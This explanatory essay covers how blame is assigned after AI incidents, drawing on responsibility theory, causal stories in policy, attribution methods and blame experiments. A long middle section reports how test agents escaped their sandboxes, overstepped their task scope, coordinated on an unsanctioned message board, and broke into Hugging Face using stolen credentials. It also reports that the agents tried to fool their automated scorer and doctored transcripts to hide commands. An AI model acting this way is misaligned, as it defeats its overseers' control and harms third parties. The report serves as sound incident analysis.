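# Who gets blamed after a serious AI incident, and how that shapes policy

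## Who can be blamed for an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment, or comes close to doing so. Blame is the judgement that someone or something caused the harm and deserves censure for it. People often disagree about who is to blame because several parties are usually involved with one system. The developer trained the model, the deployer used it in a product or service, and the user gave it a task. A government may have approved the system or neglected to regulate it. The disagreement matters for policy because policymakers normally aim a new rule at whichever party they think was at fault. No AI incident has yet been a mass-casualty disaster, so any claim about how people would assign blame after one is an inference from smaller AI harms and other kinds of disaster.

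Suppose that a regional network of hospitals uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, to look after its computers. A developer trained the underlying model. A health-software company built the agent on top of it and sold it to the hospitals, whose technicians give it jobs to do. One night the agent locks the staff out of the patient records and shuts down the servers. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances drive to hospitals an hour away, and some patients die. By the next day five accounts are going round:

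- The developer was careless. It had seen the model take drastic shortcuts in testing, released it anyway and told its customers nothing.
- The deployer was careless. The software company gave the agent an administrator's powers and let it use them without a person's approval.
- A malicious user did it. A criminal with a technician's stolen password told the agent to shut the network down, meaning to demand a ransom.
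- A hostile state did it, through hackers in its pay.
- The technology is uncontrollable. The agent arrived at the shutdown by a route that nobody intended and nobody could have foreseen.

The accounts that blame a criminal or a hostile state both describe misuse, in which a person directs the system to cause harm. The last account describes misalignment, in which a system pursues goals or uses means that its developer and user did not intend (a real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test). The developer may also have been careless in either case, by neglecting its defences against criminals or ignoring odd behaviour in its own tests. So several of the five accounts may be true at once, and people who agree on every fact of the incident can still disagree about whom to blame.

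### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of that disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which covers at least four things.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind of responsibility. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a given person's act or omission. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, revises this test to handle the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse were valid for one person, it would be valid for each of the others, and nobody would have caused the harm. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, supposing that no other act would have been enough to produce the harm. A person who passes this test is only one causal factor among many. Calling that person *the* cause requires a further judgement about what others were entitled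 to expect of them. An oil executive who neglected a duty may be the right person to name as the cause of a spill, even if he contributed less to it than the workers on the rig. In the hospital case, the training of the model, the administrator's powers and the stolen password could all pass the test.

To be morally responsible, a person must also not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson interprets both excuses narrowly. Ignorance does not excuse people who arranged not to know or were negligent in not knowing. An executive can be responsible for a blunder he did not foresee if he should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, the business-school researchers Killoran and Park (2026) argue that present AI systems cannot be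 morally responsible because they lack the necessary capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair.

A party is legally responsible for an incident if courts or statutes penalize it or require it to pay compensation. Killoran and Park roughly divide this responsibility into product liability for developers, negligence and the duty of care for deployers, and contributory negligence for users. Thompson points out that a state can fine a company without first deciding whether companies can be morally guilty.

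Political responsibility belongs to people who hold office. A health minister answers to parliament and voters for a hospital collapse during her tenure, even if she had never heard of the agent. The consequences can be severe or very light. Thompson complains of individuals who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences.

### From developer to user

When many people contribute to one result, one of these four kinds can easily be present without the others. Thompson (1980) made this difficulty familiar as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. His later work extends the point to oil companies and banks.

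Thompson rejects blaming only individuals, because that punishes some people who could not have prevented the harm. He also rejects blaming only the organisation, because that treats every member as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each one did. He thinks inquiries could go much further than they do in finding individual fault, but he accepts that this would not fully account for the harm, because everyone's mistakes added together still look small beside the damage.

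An AI system lengthens the chain of responsibility because it involves several organisations, each with many people who contribute. In the hospital case, a tester at the developer noted the drastic shortcuts, and a manager read the note and approved the release. An engineer at the software company left the agent's permissions wide because narrow ones kept breaking it. A technician reused a password. None of them did anything major, and each can truthfully point to someone further along the chain.

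The parties may disagree about whether the AI system contributed to the harm at all. In 2023, families of dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that its algorithm nH Predict wrongly denied care that physicians had approved. According to Killoran and Park, the plaintiffs say the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth replies that the tool served only as a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still open in April 2026, when Killoran and Park wrote about it.

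The people who run an inquiry have their own reasons to avoid saying who was at fault. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 openly declined to assign individual blame, and Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs as saying later that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart. Thompson proposes that organisations name specific overseers, independent and well informed, to find and repair defects in their structure, so that after the next failure everyone knows who had the duty to prevent it. He admits the irony that this adds to the number of people who share responsibility.

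The problem of many hands is that too many people are candidates for blame, but Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with machines that learn there may be no candidate at all. In his account, people are responsible for an action only if they understood it and could have acted otherwise. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it specifies what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a man burns his house down with a candle that burned normally, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because candles are not supposed to explode.

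A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagines an elevator in an office tower that adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost to his firm. The passenger did nothing wrong. The manufacturer built a sound learning algorithm and could not have predicted what it would do. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some mistakes. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

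Killoran and Park do not mention Matthias, but they supply an objection to his argument. They observe that full traceability is also rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where responsibility attaches to the decisions people made in design, deployment and governance. On this view, people can assign responsibility for the elevator without explaining why it behaved as it did that morning, by asking who decided to install it and with what testing and warnings.

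Matthias and Thompson set different standards for how much a person must foresee to be responsible. Matthias rejects the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict its machines statistically, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against the next error. Thompson's standard requires much less than a guarantee. By that standard, a developer that knows its agents occasionally take destructive shortcuts cannot plead ignorance when one of them does. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the elevators without properly describing their dangers. The remaining responsibility gap is smaller than his title suggests, covering only harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, from systems whose makers tested them properly and were honest about the risks. It is unclear how many AI incidents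 would fit that description.

### Causal stories and their remedies

Few people in politics work through these distinctions. Most tell a story about what caused the harm. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted these stories by four kinds of cause, based on whether someone acted on purpose and whether they intended the result.

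An accidental cause involves neither purpose nor intention. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on a later version of her scheme, gives fires, hurricanes and floods as examples. An intentional cause involves both, and the chapter's examples include companies that chose profit over controlling their pollution. With an inadvertent cause, people act on purpose but, through carelessness or an unforeseen side effect, bring about something they did not intend. With a mechanical cause, somebody wants the result, but the thing that brings it about only carries out that person's will.

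The stories are useful to people who already have a remedy in mind. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* describes them as a way to persuade policymakers to adopt a particular solution. The list below classifies the five accounts of the hospital shutdown and gives the remedies each would most naturally support.

| Account | Kind of cause | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | Inadvertent | Compulsory testing before release; damages from the developer |
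| Careless deployer | Inadvertent | Limits on what an agent may do without human approval; damages from the deployer |
| Malicious user | Intentional, with the agent as a mechanical link | Prosecution; identity checks and tighter access |
| Hostile state | Intentional, with hackers and agent as mechanical links | Sanctions or retaliation; stronger national cyber defences |
| Uncontrollable technology | Accidental | Compensation from a common fund; limits or a ban on that class of system |

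The sorting is less stable than the table suggests. For example, a developer has good reason to blame a malicious user, because that makes the model a tool that did what a criminal told it to do. This explanation holds only if the agent did follow the criminal's instructions. If the logs show that the criminal asked for a copy of the patient records and the agent shut down the servers on its own initiative, the explanation doesn't cover the shutdown, and the developer's testing comes back into question.

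There is a larger ambiguity in the last row. When a loss is nobody's fault, Matthias notes, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance, which is the ordinary response to an accident. Yet people who call a technology uncontrollable often want someone to stop building it. That demand doesn't fit a loss that is nobody's fault, so they have to change the story and say that somebody chose to release a system nobody could control. The accident then becomes an inadvertent harm with a culprit. Which remedy is adopted, and whether it speeds up AI development or restrains it, depends on much besides the logic of the stories.

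### Who responds after harm

Real incidents give some idea of who comes forward to answer for them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that volunteers and editors assemble mainly from news reports. It analysed all 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports in a copy downloaded in March 2025, with a close reading of the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a "response".

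The editors had meant the tag for official statements by the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 reports with the tag were such statements (one passage of the paper gives the total as 64, but its other figures agree with 163). Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began tweeting racist and antisemitic remarks within a day of its launch. An operator of security robots issued an incident report after one of its machines collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. All the statements promised improvement, and none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

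More often, a company spoke only when a journalist or regulator asked, and then it tended to shift the blame to its suppliers or customers. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-written articles under invented authors' names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, its developer said customers could tailor the model themselves.

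Incidents with a known culprit were no more likely to have a tagged response in the database. A single organisation was both developer and deployer in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which neither party was known made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. These numbers are small, with about 14 incidents in the second case, and the responses are not all of the same kind. When no developer or deployer is known, a response can only come from somebody else, such as a victim, a school or a legislator. The figures are therefore better evidence of how strongly people demanded an answer than of whether anyone at fault gave one.

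A company's response also seems to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay harmed ordinary users, but opened an official probe within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative, since there are so few cases. They also found no response from any large technology company when a third-party business had deployed its language model. They report only one response to harm by government bodies, such as wrongful arrests. It described new safeguards on the Detroit police's use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

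These proportions don't describe AI harm in general. The database draws almost entirely on English-language media reports and favours surprising or controversial incidents, and a few prolific submitters supplied much of its content. It is also a poor guide to the hospital case. A developer may be unable to stay silent after a string of deaths, even if silence works after a chatbot says something offensive, so it might not leave the software company to face the questions as these patterns would suggest.

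The most fully documented public reaction took place in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-generated nude images of schoolgirls circulated at a high school in 2023. Parents organised, the police investigated but recovered no images, and one 14-year-old student took the matter to lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against making and sharing such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. In Stone's terms, the legislators treated the harm as having an intentional cause. Richards and colleagues observe that across the deepfake cases, lawmakers focused almost exclusively on the perpetrators, and the debate overlooked the social media companies whose anonymous accounts made perpetrators so hard to find.

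## Working out what happened and whose system did it

Each of the five accounts of the hospital shutdown includes claims that records could confirm or refute, such as which instructions the agent received and whose password opened the session. Attribution means using such records to establish which system, operator and sponsor caused an event, with a stated degree of confidence. For an AI incident, this usually requires answering five questions. The victim can often answer the early ones alone, but the companies that made or ran the system tend to hold the evidence for the later ones.

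| Question | Evidence that answers it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an attack or a fault? | Logs of logins, commands and changed settings | The victim |
| Was an AI system involved? | The speed, pattern and mistakes of the recorded actions | The victim |
| Which model was it? | Model fingerprinting; records of the model's use | The victim has the traces, the developer the records |
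| Who ran it? | Account and payment records, agent identifiers, network addresses | The developer or deployer, and firms whose machines the agent passed through |
| Was it misuse, misalignment or an ordinary malfunction? | The agent's instructions; transcripts of its actions and reasoning | The developer, deployer or user |

The best-documented case so far is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. But nearly everything publicly known about it comes from a report and a conference talk by OpenAI, a blog post by Hugging Face, and a report by two outside research groups, as Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

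### An outage that was an attack

When a computer service stops working, an overload and an attack look much the same to its users. To tell them apart, investigators search the logs for things a fault does not produce, such as a new, unauthorised administrator account. In this case, OpenAI faced the question before Hugging Face had any reason to ask it.

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service in May. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym,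 a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The shared service went down late on 4 July. The immediate cause was the volume of the agents' activity, and the outage could have passed for an ordinary overload. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, altered settings, and added programs that could run commands. Agents had already gained an administrator's powers over the service on 26 June. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

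The outage was both a fault and a side effect of an attack, and traces of the attack had been on OpenAI's machines for more than a week before anyone recognised them. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant, and that with hindsight some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

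### Signs of an AI intruder

On 8 July agents reached the internet again. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), starts on 9 July because it also includes what the agents did on an outside machine they had taken over as a base. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset that gave them a way into the company's servers. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several of the company's computer clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

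Hugging Face caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through its security alerts. The company then used other AI agents to read the log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused this work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

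Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, lists the behaviour that pointed to an AI agent. According to the summary in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, the intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed brilliant moves with pointless commands. It did many things in parallel, often by inefficient routes that no human would take. It also filled the logs with thousands of lines of hallucinated text and left encryption keys behind. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* adds that the agent probably repeated itself because its parallel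 copies lost track of what the others had done.

Some of these signs are stronger than others. An ordinary script can repeat itself and work in parallel, but thousands of lines of invented text are hard to explain without a language model. Help Net Security warns that the signs may change as models improve, and a human intruder could in principle fake them. Even reliable signs would prove only that software chose the individual steps, and a person might still have chosen the target. Hugging Face referred to an "attacker" and reported the matter to law enforcement, as it would have for a criminal.

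### Which model, and who ran it

Hugging Face could not identify the model. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither was right, and the company had not listed the possibility that a developer's own test had gone wrong.

Two technical methods can help investigators at this point, though neither would have helped Hugging Face much. One is model fingerprinting, where investigators use patterns in the wording, formatting and mistakes of text or code to infer which model produced it. They need samples from each candidate model for comparison. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and outsiders had no samples of its output. About 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which an investigator might have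 recognised, but that would have made suspects of OpenAI and every customer who used the model.

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the services it uses, so that they can trace the agent to the account or organisation responsible for it. This only works if the agent presents its own label. OpenAI's agents worked through other people's accounts, using the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and storing files in a stranger's account at a service that OpenAI does not name. Their outside base was a container rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Anyone who followed the account names in Hugging Face's logs would first have found bystanders.

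The two companies found the answer almost by accident, when they compared records. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about activity inside the company's own network. At the time, nobody saw a link to Hugging Face. While investigating the alert on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored in the stranger's account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one.

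Two more matches supported the connection. Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's internal service and the same storage account. A network name alone would have been weak evidence, because an intruder can plant one or may also have broken into the company it belongs to. Three matches between separately kept records are much stronger evidence. Hugging Face could not have made this comparison alone, because it did not know what was in OpenAI's files. Without the second alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make it.

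OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on 21 July, but took longer to shut them all down. It halted the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after it had worked out that the agents were its own. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning on 26 May to this last shutdown.

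### Misuse, misalignment or malfunction

Once investigators know whose system caused the harm, they still need to find out whether anyone intended it. An employee could have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, or a badly written task could have seemed to permit it. OpenAI held all the evidence on this point, which was the agents' instructions and written reasoning. It invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

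About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. All or nearly all had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks. Their instructions made clear that they should exploit one specified weakness in a target program and that any other approach would fail. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope but took part anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined.

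METR found no person directing the agents towards Hugging Face, which is good evidence against misuse. The case for misalignment is also strong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Nobody intended the means the agents used, though the law scholar Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, a high score on the benchmark.

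A defect in the ExploitGym benchmark helped cause the incident. Its creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not earned. They then spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR therefore thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

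The first explanations gave a different motive. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain the test solutions, and Hugging Face gave the same motive in its timeline. The correction makes the behaviour a little more worrying, because studying how to deceive an examiner is more general than stealing one set of answers. However, whenever METR's researchers saw agents reason about altering transcripts, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

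It is less clear why so many agents went along. They received requests and assignments from other agents on the board and may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behavior, but METR did not have the remit to investigate. If so, part of what looks like misalignment is a habit the agents learned in training and carried into a setting nobody had planned for.

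Nguyen and colleagues object to the whole approach. They want investigators to begin with the decisions of OpenAI's managers, and they warn that calling agents "rogue" or "misaligned" helps the company build its defence. Their warning is about blame and is compatible with METR's findings. The agents used methods that nobody intended, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its internal services.

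### What the outside investigators could see

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, starting with a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI asked them back twice in August, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the prototype, which the company had locked away. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

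OpenAI set the period for study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions. OpenAI suggested one of them, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The researchers also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

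A good deal lay outside the agreement:

- the agents' message boards and internet access in May
- the takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- attacks on targets other than Hugging Face
- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, of its investigation and of its planned repairs
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern

The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. What is known about the warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself, and these warnings matter most in judging whether the company was careless.

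The records from within the period had weaknesses too. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such alterations. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious experiments. It looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out. The message board may also have been altered, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained powers that would probably have let them edit or delete entries. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent.

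To test how complete their data were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant traffic on the board, and that the collection included a little over 90% of the agents' activity there.

The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious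 code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no instance of its analysts lying to it, but could not rule it out.

These limits affect some findings more than others. Hugging Face's logs independently confirm that a swarm of AI agents carried out the intrusion, and the matching credentials tie those agents to OpenAI. The conclusion about what the agents were trying to achieve is much less certain, because it depends on transcripts that OpenAI selected, and mostly on how OpenAI's model interpreted them.

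### Putting numbers on the clues

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much each clue should change an investigator's mind. The investigator gives every explanation a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the chance of finding the clue if that explanation is true. The investigator then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

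Suppose a company finds an AI intruder in its network and considers whether it came from a hostile state, a criminal, or a developer's test that escaped. The company first finds comments in a foreign language in the intruder's code. Later, a developer searches its own logs and finds a match with the intrusion. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | State | Criminal | Escaped test |
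|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the foreign-language comments | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the comments | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of a match in the developer's logs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Probability after the match | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

For the comments, the three products are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.06, which add up to 0.49, and dividing each by 0.49 gives the third row. The same procedure, starting from the third row, gives the last. (It assumes that the two clues are independent, meaning that under any one explanation, finding the comments does not make a match more or less likely.)

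The foreign-language comments would make headlines, but they are weak evidence because criminals and language models also write in foreign languages. They are only twice as likely under a state attack as under an escaped test. Before the match arrives, the company considers the escaped test, which is the true explanation, the least probable of the three. The match is 90 times as likely under an escaped test as under either alternative, which is enough to make the escaped test the most probable explanation.

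Hugging Face was in a similar position from 16 to 20 July, except that it had not thought of the true explanation. Schneier says the same intrusion would have been an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. A government might then have felt it had to respond during those four days, with only the weaker kind of clue as evidence.

In the example, one of the suspects holds the decisive evidence. Weil makes the same point about lawsuits, where the developer holds the evidence of what it did wrong. Suppose the developer searches its logs and reports no match. If it is certain to be honest, the probability of an escaped test falls from 0.12 to about 0.01. If it would hide half of the matches it found, the probability falls only to about 0.07. A suspect's denial is therefore much weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to lose. OpenAI's admission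 was more believable than a denial would have been, because it was against the company's interest and Hugging Face had records to check it against.

### When the developer has no useful records

All this depends on some developer having logs to search and on the account names in them being genuine. The names can be wrong if someone uses a stolen access key, the secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to a hosted model so that the developer knows whom to charge. If a criminal uses a hospital's key to request an attack, the request appears in the developer's records under the hospital's name. The developer may still have the requests themselves, which would show which model was used and what instructions it was given, and so help investigators decide between misuse and misalignment. To find the person, they would have to trace the network connection, which an intruder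 can route through other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did at Modal.

Investigators have much less to work with when the attacker used an open-weight model. The model runs on the user's own computer, so its developer receives no requests, has no account or transcript to search, and cannot switch the model off. Fingerprinting might still identify the model, but not who used it, since anyone could have downloaded it. The instructions exist only on the attacker's machines, so investigators need to seize those machines or find something the agents left behind. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while it was fighting off the intrusion and used them to rebuild much of the timeline, but a more careful attacker would have left less behind.

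In the worked example, this means that a criminal or a state using an open-weight model would leave every developer with nothing to find. If all the developers searched honestly and found nothing, an escaped test from one of their own laboratories would be very unlikely. The empty search would not help distinguish a criminal from a state, because it is equally likely in either case. The odds would stay at about seven to five in favour of a criminal, the same as after considering the foreign-language comments.

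## How people split blame between the machine and the humans behind it

The public starts assigning blame before investigators know whose system caused a harm and whether anyone intended it, which may take weeks to learn. Psychologists study these judgements mainly with vignettes, short invented stories in which they change a detail and ask readers how much each party is to blame. In these experiments, many people blame the AI system itself, although it cannot pay compensation or answer to voters. This matters for policy because people who blame the machine may blame the humans behind it less.

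### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (2014), by the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, describes the series of judgements that lead people to blame. People consider whether a party caused the harm and, if so, whether it meant to. If the harm was intentional, they consider the party's reasons; if not, they consider whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. This is called a path model because each answer determines what people consider next.

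Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that objected to the word "rogue", applied the model to an AI agent that deletes a firm's data. In their story, the owner of an online electronics store manages a server that he shares with his neighbour, a restaurant owner. The store owner ignores two emails advising him to make backups and label his files. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes any order data older than a week is useless, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the store, which loses $100,000.

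| Party | Caused the loss? | Meant to? | Obligation to prevent it? | Capacity to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store owner (victim) | Yes, he set up the shared server | No | Yes, he had promised to manage it properly | Yes, with backups and labels |
| AI company (developer and deployer) | Yes, its product deleted the data | No | No, it had no duty to check whose data it was | Yes, it could have made the agent ask first |
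| Restaurant owner (user) | Yes, his request led to the deletion | No | No, he had no part in running the server | Yes, he could have mentioned the store's data |

The model predicts that the store owner gets the most blame, because he had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm. If the restaurant owner had told the agent to wipe his neighbour's files, the model would treat the harm as intentional and predict that he gets the most blame instead.

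Across four such stories, the model predicted fairly well which party would receive more blame. When two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the one with more of the remaining factors received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting how much fault each party would receive. Parties with identical factors received shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% by chance.

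The table has no row for the agent. The agent caused the loss and could have asked for permission, but readers have to decide whether software can have intentions or obligations. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% and said it could only do what the deployer's settings allowed.

### Misuse, misalignment and the developer

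Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how much a person's intentions change the blame people assign to the machine. They recruited British and American adults online for five experiments about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. In the misuse version, a user named Henry Brown orders the hack. In the misalignment version, he only asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and it chooses the hack itself. In a third version, Brown only tells the AI about his political ambitions, and it chooses both the goal and the means.

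Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Between 52 and 56 people judged each of the first three versions below, and about 80 judged each of the last two.

| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
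| User orders the hack; developer had found that the AI could plan attacks on banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack; developer had neglected safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

As the path model predicts, people blamed Brown far more when he intended the crime. When the AI chose the method itself, Brown's blame rating fell by about 37 points and the AI's rose by about 26, so the AI received more blame than he did. Giving the AI even more independence made no further difference.

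The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he did it. A human received 87 for the crime whether he gave the order or carried it out. An AI received 57 for giving the order and 47 for carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, who is freer to refuse.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such reduction in blame for machines. Their three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and this effect was the same size for both. The results may be compatible, because a machine that acts independently has no human instructions to excuse it.

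Adding a negligent developer to the misalignment story lowered blame of the user, Brown, from 49.7 to 36.4, while blame of the AI hardly changed. Brown was blamed less even though the new story also faulted him for going grocery shopping and leaving the AI unsupervised. In the misuse story, adding the developer did not significantly change blame of the user. A careless user may therefore be blamed less when a developer's failings come to light, but a criminal probably won't be. The evidence for the careless user is fragile, because the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and comes from comparing two separately recruited groups, with average ages of 38 and 46.

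Participants blamed a developer that released a system it knew could help attack banks about as much as one that neglected tests that might have revealed the danger. But the scenario with the developer that knew of the danger also included a criminal, who may have drawn some of the anger away from the developer, so the result doesn't show that participants don't care what a developer knew.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that executed it. In the misalignment version, blame of the user fell from 50 to 28, a larger drop than the negligent developer produced, even though the user's actions were the same. Describing the machinery in more detail seems to give people more things to blame, which could help anyone whose part in an incident was small or hard to see.

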